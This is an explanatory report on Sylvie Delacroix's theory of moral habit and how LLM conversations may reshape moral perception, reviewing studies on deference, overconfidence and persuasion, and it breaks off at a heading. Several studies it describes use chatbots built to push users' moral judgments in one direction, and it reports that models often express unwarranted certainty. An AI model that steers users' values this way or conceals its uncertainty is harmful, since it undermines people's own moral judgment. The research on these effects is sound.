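# Sylvie Delacroix on how large language models may reshape moral habits

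## What does Sylvie Delacroix mean by moral habit and moral perception?

Sylvie Delacroix is a philosopher and legal theorist who studies the role of habit in moral life. Her recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce language from large amounts of text and which most people encounter as chatbots. She argues that regular conversation with an LLM could change what people notice about one another, and how they respond, before they deliberate. Her argument rests on a theory of habit she set out in a 2022 book. The theory is mostly philosophical, accompanied by one experiment on doctors and one classroom pilot.

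Delacroix began in legal theory, with a 2006 book on where legal norms get their binding force. The questions behind her work on habit go back to a research leave at University College London in 2011. According to King's College London's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, she now holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law there and directs the Centre for Data Futures; with Neil Lawrence she also devised data trusts, which let groups pool their legal rights over their data under a trustee. In spring 2025 she was a Montgomery Fellow at Dartmouth College, where she lectured on "The Architecture of Moral Attention". According to Dartmouth's *Sylvie Delacroix*, her subjects include conversation as a "moral experimentation window" and how LLMs communicate uncertainty that can't be quantified. Her interests in law and chatbots are connected because a legal system and an algorithm can both take over reasoning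 that people would otherwise do for themselves, and she wants to know how this affects people's habits.

### What counts as a habit

In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix (2022) sets only two conditions for how a habit forms. Someone has to repeat a movement, a posture or a line of thought, and at some point the pattern has to slip from that person's awareness, at least for a moment. In her example, a runner who must talk herself into going out at seven every morning does not have the habit of jogging yet, but she does if she finds herself on the pavement in running kit five minutes before a video call that she spent the previous evening preparing for. Researchers who experiment on animals tend to define a habit as an action that the animal keeps repeating after the reward has gone, which Delacroix finds too narrow for people.

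People can later become aware of a habit again. During a pandemic, people who greet everyone with a handshake can think about it, hold back and train themselves to do something else, and they still have the habit while they do so. Much of the theory depends on this point. If habits were mindless by definition, they would also be rigid, and nobody would need to ask what keeps them open to change. Delacroix therefore uses the word for everything from nervous tics to shared social practices, an understanding she calls "unapologetically wide". Claims about habit in this sense are hard to check because no single test could measure it.

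A moral habit is a settled way of noticing, feeling or responding that operates before deliberation and affects how one treats others. The following example is invented for this report. Maya's manager likes to open meetings with a joke. One morning the joke is about the accent of Tomasz, who has just joined. Everyone laughs, including Maya, and the meeting moves on, but she feels a faint discomfort that she can't explain. Her laugh was a moral habit because she didn't decide to laugh along with the boss, yet it affects how Tomasz fares in that room.

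### Why ethics leans on habit

Many philosophers, influenced mainly by Kant, hold that ethics begins where habit ends. On this view, people are moral agents because they can step back from what they usually do and ask whether it is right. Delacroix agrees that people can do this, but she thinks they do it rarely compared with how often they act decently without reasoning. She quotes an office scene from Francisco Varela, a biologist and philosopher, in which a topic comes up that embarrasses your secretary and you change the subject with a humorous remark. You perceive the embarrassment and deal with it before you have time to weigh principles.

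Research on expertise gives this some support. Delacroix draws on studies of nurses in neonatal intensive care who detected life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. They learned to do this through long exposure, without being given rules to follow, so habits can hold knowledge. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who started with opposing views of intuition, agreed that it becomes reliable mainly in regular environments with good feedback. An office meeting offers neither. When Maya laughed, her manager was pleased, and perhaps Tomasz smiled too, but those reactions were poor feedback on whether she should have laughed. The nurses' example therefore doesn't show that moral habits usually hold such knowledge.

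A harder objection is that if people learn morality by absorbing the habits of their society, it is unclear what can be said against someone who absorbed the habits of Nazi Germany. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought this problem ruled out any account of morality as conformity, and he turned to self-chosen principles. Delacroix draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Adolf Eichmann cited Kant's categorical imperative to explain why he made no exceptions for particular Jews. A German pharmacist named Kretschmer, who served in a unit that took part in mass executions, wrote home that it was a weakness not to be able to stand the sight of the dead, and that the cure was to do it more often until it became a habit. In her reading, the revulsion was the sound response, and the arguments for suppressing it came from ideology.

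Delacroix concedes that a handful of diaries and letters cannot support a general conclusion. They also show only cases where reasoning suppresses a good intuition. A theory of moral habit has to address the many bad intuitions that reasoning ought to correct, too.

### How habits stay open, and how they harden

Delacroix calls a habit "plastic" if it remains open to revision. A habit stays plastic partly because the person can still bring it back to awareness. A pianist's trained fingers free her to think about the music, but the advantage fades once she can no longer attend to what her fingers are doing. The habit must also be able to change when her aims do.

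Revising a moral habit can also mean revising one's picture of oneself. A chess player who misses a move has only made a mistake at chess, but if Maya concludes that her laugh helped to humiliate someone, she has to reconsider whether she is as considerate a colleague as she thought. That is unpleasant, and people build defences against it. Delacroix does not want to remove these defences altogether. Following William James, she treats habit as a structure that yields to influence, but not all at once, since a person transformed by every new experience would have no character left.

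Hardening can happen to decent people, because repetition dulls the feeling that would otherwise alert them to a situation that needs fresh thought. Delacroix returns several times to G. K. Chesterton's remark that the trouble with judges and policemen is that they have "got used to it", not that they are wicked or stupid. They look at the prisoner and see "the usual man in the usual place". Certainty has a similar effect. A professional who already has a complete theory of good practice has little reason to question it in light of a particular client. Delacroix therefore stresses humility, in Socrates' sense of knowing what one does not know.

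She has tested a small part of this. With Xueni Pan and other colleagues, she designed a virtual-reality consultation for 64 family doctors and trainees. The patient had a heart condition and had received conflicting advice from two specialists. He anxiously asked what to do while behaving aggressively towards his young son. The team varied how obvious the aggression was and how hard the specialists' letters were to read, and a panel of ten scored the doctors' notes for awareness that the child might be at risk. Experience made no significant difference, though one might expect practice to free doctors' attention for the boy. Doctors who were less stressed, less neurotic, more agreeable and more extroverted tended to do better.

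This finding counts against the idea that years of practice alone make people better at noticing moral issues. Delacroix interprets it as consistent with her view that breaking a habit, here the habit of concentrating on the medical problem, is emotionally difficult, and that some people can bear this difficulty more easily. However, the link with personality surprised the researchers, the study may have been too small to detect the effect of the harder letters, and nobody measured habit directly.

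### Moral perception and the overlooked other

Moral perception is the trained ability to notice what matters morally in a particular situation, and it determines which questions a person deliberates about. The doctors who missed the boy's distress, for example, never considered whether to act on it. *Habitual Ethics?* refers more often to attention and discernment; "moral perception" appears in the title of a 2025 paper by Delacroix on judges who use LLMs.

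The idea comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that philosophers focused too much on the moment of choice. People spend their days looking at others in generous or grudging ways, and this slowly builds up a sense of what has value, so that at the moment of choice "most of the business of choosing is already over". Murdoch called this the work of attention. Delacroix uses it to explain how people can start to criticise their habits. Her theory needs such an explanation because she rejects any standpoint outside human life from which to judge habits, which leaves people only other habits, feelings and practices to draw on. She answers that attention can be a way of having habits, in which a person responds as usual but remains ready for something unexpected. It need not be a separate faculty that supervises habit.

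Above all, we need to notice other people. Delacroix's term is "responsiveness to the other", or other-responsiveness, and by "the other" she means anyone we have not learned to see as calling for our engagement. She doesn't ask us to be responsive to everybody all the time, which no one can do. Other-responsiveness also differs from empathy, since a doctor who feels strongly for the frightened patient may overlook the patient's son because of that feeling. In Maya's office the other is Tomasz, whom everyone can see but who is left out of the laughter.

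Delacroix illustrates how the capacity fades by rewriting another of Varela's scenes, in which a passer-by hears an accident and immediately looks for a way to help. In her version, a commuter in freezing weather steps around a pair of feet sticking out of a covered passageway, adjusts a scarf and considers the flowery pattern on the blanket. The commuter has even opted in to a local tax to help the homeless, but both the sight and the skill of stepping around it have become routine.

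The weak point here is that people have no way to check whether their attention has succeeded. Delacroix acknowledges that nobody can tell in advance who the overlooked other is. Feelings also respond to things that have nothing to do with morality. She mentions, for example, a study in which a disgusting smell made people like gay men less. Maya's discomfort might be a perception of something wrong, or she might just dislike her manager, and the two can feel much alike to her.

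Institutions and machines matter to Delacroix's theory because they can make attention seem unnecessary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a legal system can run on the commitment of its officials while everyone else merely obeys, and that such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike", with the sheep headed for the slaughterhouse. Delacroix tries to explain how people get into that state. Laws spare people from weighing reasons case by case, which is a large part of their value. But people who stop weighing reasons have fewer occasions to revise their habits, and she compares their moral agency to a muscle that has gone limp. Maya, for example, might check the company's conduct policy, find nothing about accents, and let the matter drop.

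Software can make people sheep-like by a different route. The book discusses social media feeds, recommender systems and dating apps, which infer people's traits from past behaviour and arrange their surroundings to match. People then encounter little that would unsettle a habit, and they have hardly any say in how their surroundings take shape. Delacroix objects to such systems less because they manipulate people than because they leave no room for trial and error. She supports the muscle analogy with argument and scenarios, but she has no measurements of people's moral responses before and after they come to rely on such a system.

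### From unease to a stated view

Even if Maya's discomfort is a perception of something real, she can't say what it is. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought this condition was normal and worth protecting. He wrote that in a worthwhile human life, people "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". Public rules need stated reasons, but Williams warned that a public order will flatten people's experience if it ignores what they sense but can't justify.

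One can call the range between the private sense and the public reason a spectrum of articulation. It runs from tentative unease, through half-formed thoughts that someone is trying to put into words, to a stated public position. According to Delacroix, intuitions that people formed in encounters with others put pressure on the reasons they officially give, and those reasons in turn help to sort the intuitions. She argues that if people revise their principles only in the abstract, the principles lose touch with the way they now live.

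In a pilot class at University College London in 2016–17, law students debated a version of the trolley problem, in which one can divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills fewer people, and said what they would do. They then faced it in virtual reality, and most acted in a way that was incompatible with their stated position. In the seminar that followed, they were asked to reason through the mismatch. The class was a teaching exercise without a control group, so it can't show that the discussion improved anyone's judgment, but it does show that people's stated moral views can differ from how they respond when they face the choice.

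That evening Maya tells a friend about the meeting. She first says that the joke wasn't very funny, which is true but beside the point. The friend asks whether it has happened before, and Maya remembers two other times, both just as Tomasz was about to speak. She had taken the joke for a clumsy welcome. Now it looks to her like a way of keeping him quiet, and she sees her own laugh as part of how it works. The conversation has changed what she thinks happened in the room, and with it what she is likely to notice at the next meeting. Her principles are the same, since she already thought it wrong to silence people.

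Conversation can do this because it directs attention. Delacroix cites the philosophers Jasper van den Herik and Erik Rietveld, who argue that language lets people consider a situation together, point to aspects of it and find out whether they see it the same way. Talk with a friend is also provisional. Maya can try out a harsh interpretation of her manager and drop it a minute later, which would be much harder in a formal complaint. Delacroix thinks people need small-scale settings like this, and she points to the cross-disciplinary groups in which medical staff discuss their practice.

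More information would not remove all the doubt that people bring to such talk. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which remains because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. They single out ethical uncertainty as a kind of hermeneutic uncertainty that arises because human values are unfinished. More information could settle whether the joke came before Tomasz spoke, but people are still working out how much teasing colleagues owe it to one another to put up with, and they do much of that by talking.

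Who Maya talks to therefore matters a good deal. A friend who has spent years laughing at the same sort of joke might well have talked her out of her unease. A very articulate friend might have told her what to conclude before she had worked out what was bothering her. In later work, including her proposal for "transitional conversational spaces" in *Designing with Uncertainty* (2025), Delacroix asks what happens when the other party is an LLM.

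## How could talking to a language model change a person's moral habits?

Delacroix sets out her argument about LLMs mainly in *Designing with Uncertainty* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025, volume 35, article 41). She applies part of it to professional work in *Beyond Quantification*, written with 14 co-authors and, at the end of 2025, forthcoming in the Royal Statistical Society's journal *RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*. Neither paper reports an experiment on people. Together they give a step-by-step argument for how fluent replies could alter habits, and some steps are much stronger than others.

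### From a fluent reply to a changed habit

Suppose Maya types her unease into a chatbot after the meeting instead of ringing her friend. The answer is clear and relevant, so she reads it as she would a friend's message. She fills in gaps, assumes that each remark has a point, and looks for a sensible interpretation of anything odd. Delacroix calls this interpretive charity, and ordinary conversation depends on it. She thinks this experience of conversation is what sets LLMs apart from other cultural technologies, whether or not LLMs are intelligent. Her claim that people read chatbots this way is plausible, but she offers it as an observation and cites no measurement of it.

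Much more depends on her next claim, that LLMs will shape users' habits of perception and interpretation "just like any conversational partner". Her argument about human partners is that people learn to notice things by talking to others who notice different things, but for LLMs she relies on the analogy. Maya's friend knows her, asked a question out of curiosity, and will want to hear next week how things went. Talk may change perception partly because of such things, and if so, fluent text without them would change it less.

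Delacroix also describes the influence as mutual. Unlike a friend, who learns from a conversation, a chatbot's underlying model usually changes only when its developers retrain it, partly on users' messages and their ratings of its answers. The mutual shaping would therefore happen between a whole population of users and successive models.

In Delacroix's own theory, habits form through repetition, so a single conversation can't produce one, and the 2025 papers don't specify what a user would be repeating. Maya might get used to describing awkward scenes in the chatbot's terms, and then begin to notice mainly the scenes that fit those terms. Or she might get used to opening the app whenever she feels uneasy, so she rarely stays with the feeling long enough to find out what it is about. Either would count as a moral habit in Delacroix's sense, but a researcher would have to look for the first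 in what Maya notices and the second in how soon she turns to the chatbot.

Delacroix then argues that the manner of the reply matters, because voicing doubt invites the other person to keep thinking about the question, and sounding certain gives them little reason to. There is good evidence that models tend to sound certain. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people often declined to choose when the options were closely balanced, but LLMs almost never did, even when the task explicitly allowed it. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave four models 100 everyday dilemmas and counted how often the written reasoning contained no expression of doubt before the model settled on an action. For the worst model, the figure was 72 per cent. Instructing the models to set out their uncertainties first lowered the range to between 1 and 24 per cent, so developers can change this tendency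 fairly easily.

These findings are about models, so they don't establish that certainty closes off exploration in people. Delacroix herself calls the link between how doubt surfaces in conversation and how moral perception develops "remarkably under-theorized". Certainty can also start an argument. If the friend had flatly said that the manager was a bully, Maya might have started defending him and remembered things in his favour.

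The final step is scale. A large part of the public now talks to a small number of models, whereas an opinionated friend affects only a few people. Scale can multiply an effect on moral habits, but the earlier steps have to establish that the effect exists. It would narrow a society's moral outlook only if the models pushed most people in the same direction. Experiments on deference and convergence are relevant to both points.

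### How chatbots might flatten moral talk

Delacroix names two ways LLMs could make moral conversation less varied. She calls the first premature formalisation, in which a tentative thought becomes a definite statement too soon. Maya might type that she felt strange when her manager joked about a colleague's accent, and receive a paragraph that classifies the joke as a microaggression and suggests ways to raise it with HR. The classification may well be right, but she now has a position before she has remembered when the jokes come, a detail her friend's question brought out.

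The other way is context collapse, the merging of settings that people normally keep apart. People speak differently to a friend over dinner, a union representative and a disciplinary panel, and they know from these differences how firmly they have to stand by what they say. Maya could use one chat window for the first confused complaint, the formal letter and the speech to colleagues, and get much the same assured prose each time.

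Delacroix gives each of these only a clause, with no transcript to illustrate it. She also says LLMs "potentially" have this effect, and her caution is justified. A chatbot can ask Maya whether it has happened before, just as the friend did. It can also be more private than a friend, since she can try out a harsh interpretation of her manager without anyone repeating it at work. Delacroix acknowledges that large face-to-face meetings flatten moral talk too.

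Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) raise a similar worry in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, starting from words that have several legitimate meanings. When an LLM picks one meaning, it bypasses the people who would otherwise have argued about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Officials and institutions also settle the meaning of ambiguous words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think LLMs differ because they are cheap and always available, users often take their polished answers as final, and nobody can appeal against those answers as they could against a ruling. This argument is also conceptual, so it adds reasons and examples to Delacroix's case without testing it. The paper concedes that a model often has to choose one meaning to be of any help.

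The University of Copenhagen's *Conversational AI and Democratic Renewal*, the announcement of a talk that follows the same line of argument, also warns that LLMs may standardise moral discourse by favouring established ways of putting things. This is plausible because a model learns from existing text which words tend to follow which, so it readily produces familiar phrases. That would make it harder to describe experiences that nobody has named yet. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, came into use only in the 1970s, after women had compared experiences for which they had no agreed term. If each of them had instead described her experiences to a model trained on text from 1965, it might well have suggested the word "flirting".

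Two people can both learn to say "microaggression" and still disagree about whether Maya's manager committed one. Standardised wording would make people's moral views more alike only if the words also shaped what people notice, which again would require conversation to change habits.

Delacroix compares this with social media, where platforms reward certainty and indignation and penalise nuance. She thinks the problem is how people encounter disagreement, rather than filter bubbles. She accepts research suggesting that people online see plenty of opposing views, and cites an experiment in which such exposure increased political polarisation. The comparison is a little loose, though, because the reward for certainty on social media comes from an audience, which a chatbot user doesn't have. If chatbots make people more certain, they must do it by example or by supplying conclusions.

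### What a teacher can and can't score

Engineers usually suggest confidence scores as the remedy for overconfident machines. Delacroix finds these insufficient because they suit epistemic uncertainty, where information is missing, but not hermeneutic uncertainty, where interpretations differ.

The main example in *Beyond Quantification* is a teacher assessing a pupil's essay. If the teacher is unsure how well the pupil handles grammar, more marked work will help, and a system could reasonably report the answer as a score. The teacher may also wonder whether the pupil's interpretation of a novel reflects cultural bias or merely a gap in the analysis. Reading another twenty essays might not settle this, because two good teachers could read them all and still disagree about what counts as bias. Ethical uncertainty would arise when the teacher asks how far a school ought to correct a reading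 that the pupil has learned at home. Teachers' views on that are still changing.

The three kinds of uncertainty work better as aspects of a problem than as categories for whole problems, because real cases usually mix them. The teacher, for example, could remove some of the doubt by asking the pupil where the interpretation came from. In the paper's medical example, a doctor sees a patient who keeps returning with vague, shifting complaints that might point to domestic abuse. Whether someone is hurting the patient is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find. But deciding whether to ask directly, or to put a suspicion in the records, requires a judgment about safety and trust that no test result can supply.

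The distinction matters for habit because, according to Delacroix and her co-authors, the way doubt is expressed affects what people pay attention to. A figure such as "70 per cent likely to be a bacterial infection" directs the doctor to a particular variable. Doubt about what the visits mean prompts the doctor to look more widely, perhaps at the family. Delacroix and her co-authors fear that professionals who see only the first kind of doubt on their screens will lose the ability to recognise the second. They offer no measurements to support this, and Delacroix offers none for her muscle analogy.

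### Judges

Delacroix has written a separate paper on judges, "Moral Perception and Uncertainty Expression in LLM-Augmented Judicial Practice" (2025), and *Beyond Quantification* counts judging among the practices that stay alive only if their members keep questioning the foundations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that some judges already consult LLMs about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Her general argument would apply to them. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a tenant acted "reasonably" in withholding rent over a broken boiler, and a chatbot supplies one confident account of reasonable conduct. The judge then has that account in mind before looking closely at the tenant. After a hundred such cases, the judge may see only whether a tenant fits the account, much like Chesterton's judges.

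Janna van Grunsven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, develops a fuller and more pessimistic version of the worry in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026). She argues that modern law at its best helps people see one another as individuals who matter. Like Delacroix, she starts from Murdoch, but she adds enactivism, a theory of mind on which people learn from their surroundings what responses things and other people call for. A change in those surroundings can therefore make people better or worse at seeing others. Courts are part of the surroundings, and a judge who has to look a defendant in the eye sometimes finds that the general rule doesn't fit.

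Van Grunsven expects AI to do damage in four ways. Fewer judges will meet the people they judge, lawyers will train in digital skills at the expense of perception, legislators will draft laws around what machines can count, and marginalised people may stop bringing claims to a system that projects past rulings into the future. Having a human sign off on decisions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation. Her best precedent, which involved very little AI, dates from 1984, when the US Congress tied federal judges to a sentencing grid so mechanical that officials wrote a simple computer program to apply it. Congress acted partly because judges had been inconsistent and biased, and van Grunsven acknowledges how bad judges' perception can be. In the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, employers won 92 per cent of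 court cases.

That figure is a problem for anyone who wants to protect judicial perception as it stands. Van Grunsven replies that automation would preserve the bias, since the software would learn from the same rulings, and would also remove the judges who might outgrow it. Her reply is reasonable, but she supports it with philosophy and legal history, and her article includes no study comparing judges before and after they began to use AI.

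Delacroix and Van Grunsven agree that moral perception is a trainable skill, that tools can train it badly, and that a preoccupation with what can be counted is a large part of the danger. Delacroix attributes the damage to the way an LLM converses, which designers and users can change. Van Grunsven is mostly concerned with systems that predict or recommend decisions, and she thinks what matters most is the judge's capacity to be affected by another person, which no machine has. If she is right, a judge who discusses the tenant's file with a chatbot, even one that expresses uncertainty well, is still responding to a file and not to the tenant.

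Delacroix and Van Grunsven disagree less than this suggests. Delacroix accepts that technology can't replace meeting in person, and hopes only that it might make people more receptive when they do meet. Van Grunsven, a self-described techno-pessimist, concludes that Delacroix's proposal is worth exploring, and wonders whether AI could act as a sparring partner that points out a judge's likely blind spots.

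### Can anyone put a number on moral doubt?

An obvious objection to Delacroix's claim that ethical uncertainty resists quantification is that people already quantify it. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord ask what someone should do when unsure which moral view is right. Some cases need no arithmetic. In an example from Zanetti's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023), you hold two moral views, one of which permits both option A and option B while the other permits only B. B is the morally safe choice, even if you would rather have A.

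When the views conflict outright, the formal approach assigns each view a probability, called a credence, and scores how strongly each view favours each option, called its choice-worthiness. In the simplest version one multiplies the two and adds up the results:

expected choice-worthiness of an option = sum over all views of (credence in the view × choice-worthiness of the option on that view)

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she owes it to Tomasz to speak up for him, and a 60 per cent chance that doing so would be patronising. On the first view, speaking scores 10 and silence 0. On the second, speaking scores 0 and silence 2, because being a little patronising is a minor fault. Weighted by probability, speaking scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and silence 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. She should therefore speak, even though she thinks the second view is more likely to be true, because more is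 at stake if she wrongly stays silent. To make this calculation, she has to compare the stakes across rival moral views, which many philosophers doubt anyone can do.

*Beyond Quantification* grants that these methods offer principled guidance for individual decisions, but objects that they favour convergence over dialogue, and so could cut short the conversations in which a community works out how to handle its doubts. This objection would be fair against a chatbot that did the sum out of sight and gave Maya only the result, but it is weaker if she does the sum herself. She can write down 40 and 60, then change both numbers after talking to her friend, and choosing them may help her see what she wants to talk about.

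A deeper disagreement is about what Maya is unsure of. The AI Safety Book's page *Moral Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty in the standard way, as not knowing which moral beliefs are correct. Delacroix and her co-authors say ethical uncertainty comes from unfinished values "rather than from limitations in our knowledge". If they are right, there may not yet be a correct answer to assign a credence to. But they don't argue for their view, and anyone who believes in moral facts will resist it. Someone in 1750 who was unsure whether slavery was wrong seems to have been missing something, and it sounds odd to say only that values were still developing. Delacroix herself treats at least some moral questions as settled when she judges that revulsion was the sound response to mass executions.

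Computer scientists have meanwhile measured something they call moral uncertainty in the models themselves. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, presented 32 open models with thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. The dilemmas covered nine dimensions, such as young against old and many against few. The team made each model answer "1" or "2" and recorded the probability p that it gave to one of the answers. The uncertainty is then the binary entropy:

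H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1, its maximum, for an even split between two options, about 0.47 for a 90 to 10 split, and 0 for complete certainty. Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. In an earlier survey, people strongly preferred saving more lives but were unsure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both, so a model's entropy is a poor guide to which moral questions people find open.

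Kwon and colleagues also disrupted the models slightly by switching off random parts of their attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. At the higher of two settings, the preferences of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to those in the human survey. The team attributes this to reduced overconfidence, but its figures suggest a different explanation. Total entropy, which measures the spread of a model's answers over all scenarios, rose, while the average entropy within each scenario hardly changed. The models' answers had therefore become less lopsided overall and more dependent on the details of the scenario, though the models were no more hesitant about individual dilemmas.

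The experiment rules out the strongest version of Delacroix's claim, that no number can apply to moral uncertainty at all, but it suggests a better one, that a confidence score doesn't show why a model is uncertain. An even split between "1" and "2" looks the same whether the model lacks a relevant fact, the values in play conflict, or the phrasing of the question has tipped the balance. The teacher needed to know which of these was the case. Phrasing is a plausible explanation because van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found that LLMs' moral verdicts shift with the format of the question. Delacroix doesn't object to measurement as such. In *Staying with the Uncertainty* (2026), her group gives questionnaires to simulated users before and after a conversation.

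Her reply leaves practical questions open. A judge has to rule by a deadline, and keeping several interpretations open doesn't settle what the ruling should be, which is the problem the formal theories are meant to solve. A chatbot also couldn't treat every moral question as open, because it would mislead people if it presented the wrongness of slavery as a matter of interpretation. Someone must decide which questions are still open, and Delacroix would leave much of that decision to the communities that use the system, whose members may disagree about it.

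## Do people defer to language models on moral questions, and do their views converge?

Other researchers have run experiments on moral advice from LLMs, though not to test Delacroix's theory. They measured people's verdicts on dilemmas, stated values and intentions, but not moral perception, and their experiments usually involved one conversation per participant. The results are still relevant to two steps in her argument about scale: whether people adopt what a chatbot recommends, and whether this makes them more alike.

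### Advice that seems good enough

Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because an adviser gave it, rather than because the reasons convinced you. Many philosophers find this odd even between people. If you believe that eating meat is wrong only because your priest said so, you seem to have missed something. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three online studies in the UK testing whether people defer to LLMs in this way. The studies used small everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 and then discover you could get $300 online.

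In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. The advice favoured either the selfish or the generous option, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what should be done. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

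In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a live chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its supposed advice. For half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version far lower, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much. The gap in answers between those who got selfish advice and those who got generous advice widened by 24 points with the useful chatbot and 29 with the useless one, a difference that could easily be chance.

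The third study, with 663 participants, tested whether people were ignoring the source of the advice and judging the reasons. Everyone read selfish advice in one of three versions. One gave good reasons, another gave only a recommendation, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the situation, and the third gave absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not move them detectably further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it.

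The weakness of this check supports Delacroix's worry. It catches absurd claims, such as that laptops are sentient, but it wouldn't catch a fluent, sensible and slightly mistaken account of what happened in Maya's meeting, which is the kind of error a chatbot is more likely to make. People also seem to have little insight into the process. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their views had moved no further than those of people who were given none.

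The worry is also limited because people rejected the absurd advice, the shifts in the third study were small, and people in the first study followed advice just as readily when it was attributed to a philosopher. People may therefore defer to advice in general, in which case chatbots matter mainly because so many people consult the same few.

The third study doesn't quite establish deference either. The neutral summary mentioned the higher price, which is the main reason to break the promise, so participants could have worked out the reasoning themselves. The published averages also imply that people moved by about 10 points when given good reasons and 7 when given none. The team had planned its sample to detect a difference of roughly 9 points, so it may have missed a small effect of reasons.

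Arguments from an LLM can also reverse people's moral judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem and then read an LLM's case for the opposite view. About 32 per cent changed their answer in one version and 37 per cent in the other. Nobody received the counterargument from a human, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have changed as many minds.

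### How long a shift lasts

Because a brief change in moral judgment is weak evidence of a change in habit, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 124 people over three weeks in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, each with a different moral theory. One argued from deontology, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they bring, and the other from utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. They confirmed in a separate validation study that the chatbots' answers followed the intended principles.

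Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, in about 49 exchanges each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that they judged them once more on their own. In half the dilemmas a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other half the benefit is small and both theories reject the act. This lets researchers estimate a utilitarian inclination U and a deontological inclination D separately:

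U = share of acts rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Maya rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and six of the ten with large ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. This D means that when the size of the benefit doesn't determine her answer, she refuses to do harm about 86% of the time.

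The table gives the average for the inclination each chatbot promoted, on a scale centred near zero. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much people in each group differed from one another.

| Chatbot and inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot, D | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Utilitarian chatbot, U | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

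Each chatbot moved people by about one standard deviation, and roughly three quarters of the shift remained after two weeks. Each chatbot hardly changed the inclination it did not promote. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of deep internalisation, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas. People may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot, so new dilemmas would have been a better test.

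A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the shift extended to real issues. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, none of which the chatbots had discussed. People with a stronger deontological inclination after talking to the deontological chatbot tended to support new policies less. The estimated effect was largest for abortion rights, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. These estimates cover only the part of the effect statistically attributed to the measured inclination. The researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not inclinations, so the evidence linking inclination to policy views is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment doesn't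 show a lasting change in their politics.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chats shifted judgments, and the shifts were larger two weeks later, which is a surprising result from a small sample. The neutral chats had no effect, and the shifts did not extend to how severely people wanted to punish.

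Both experiments used chatbots built to push people in one direction, which most people's chatbots are not. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help them think but never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. After the conversations, people put more weight on personal goals, especially success and status, relative to their commitments to others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with the group that read the summary. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI a few minutes later.

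A moral leaning can therefore last for weeks when a chatbot argues for it across 20 dilemmas, while an ordinary conversation may have very little lasting effect. Delacroix is concerned about years of ordinary conversations, and neither result can simply be extrapolated to them.

### Narrow answers from models

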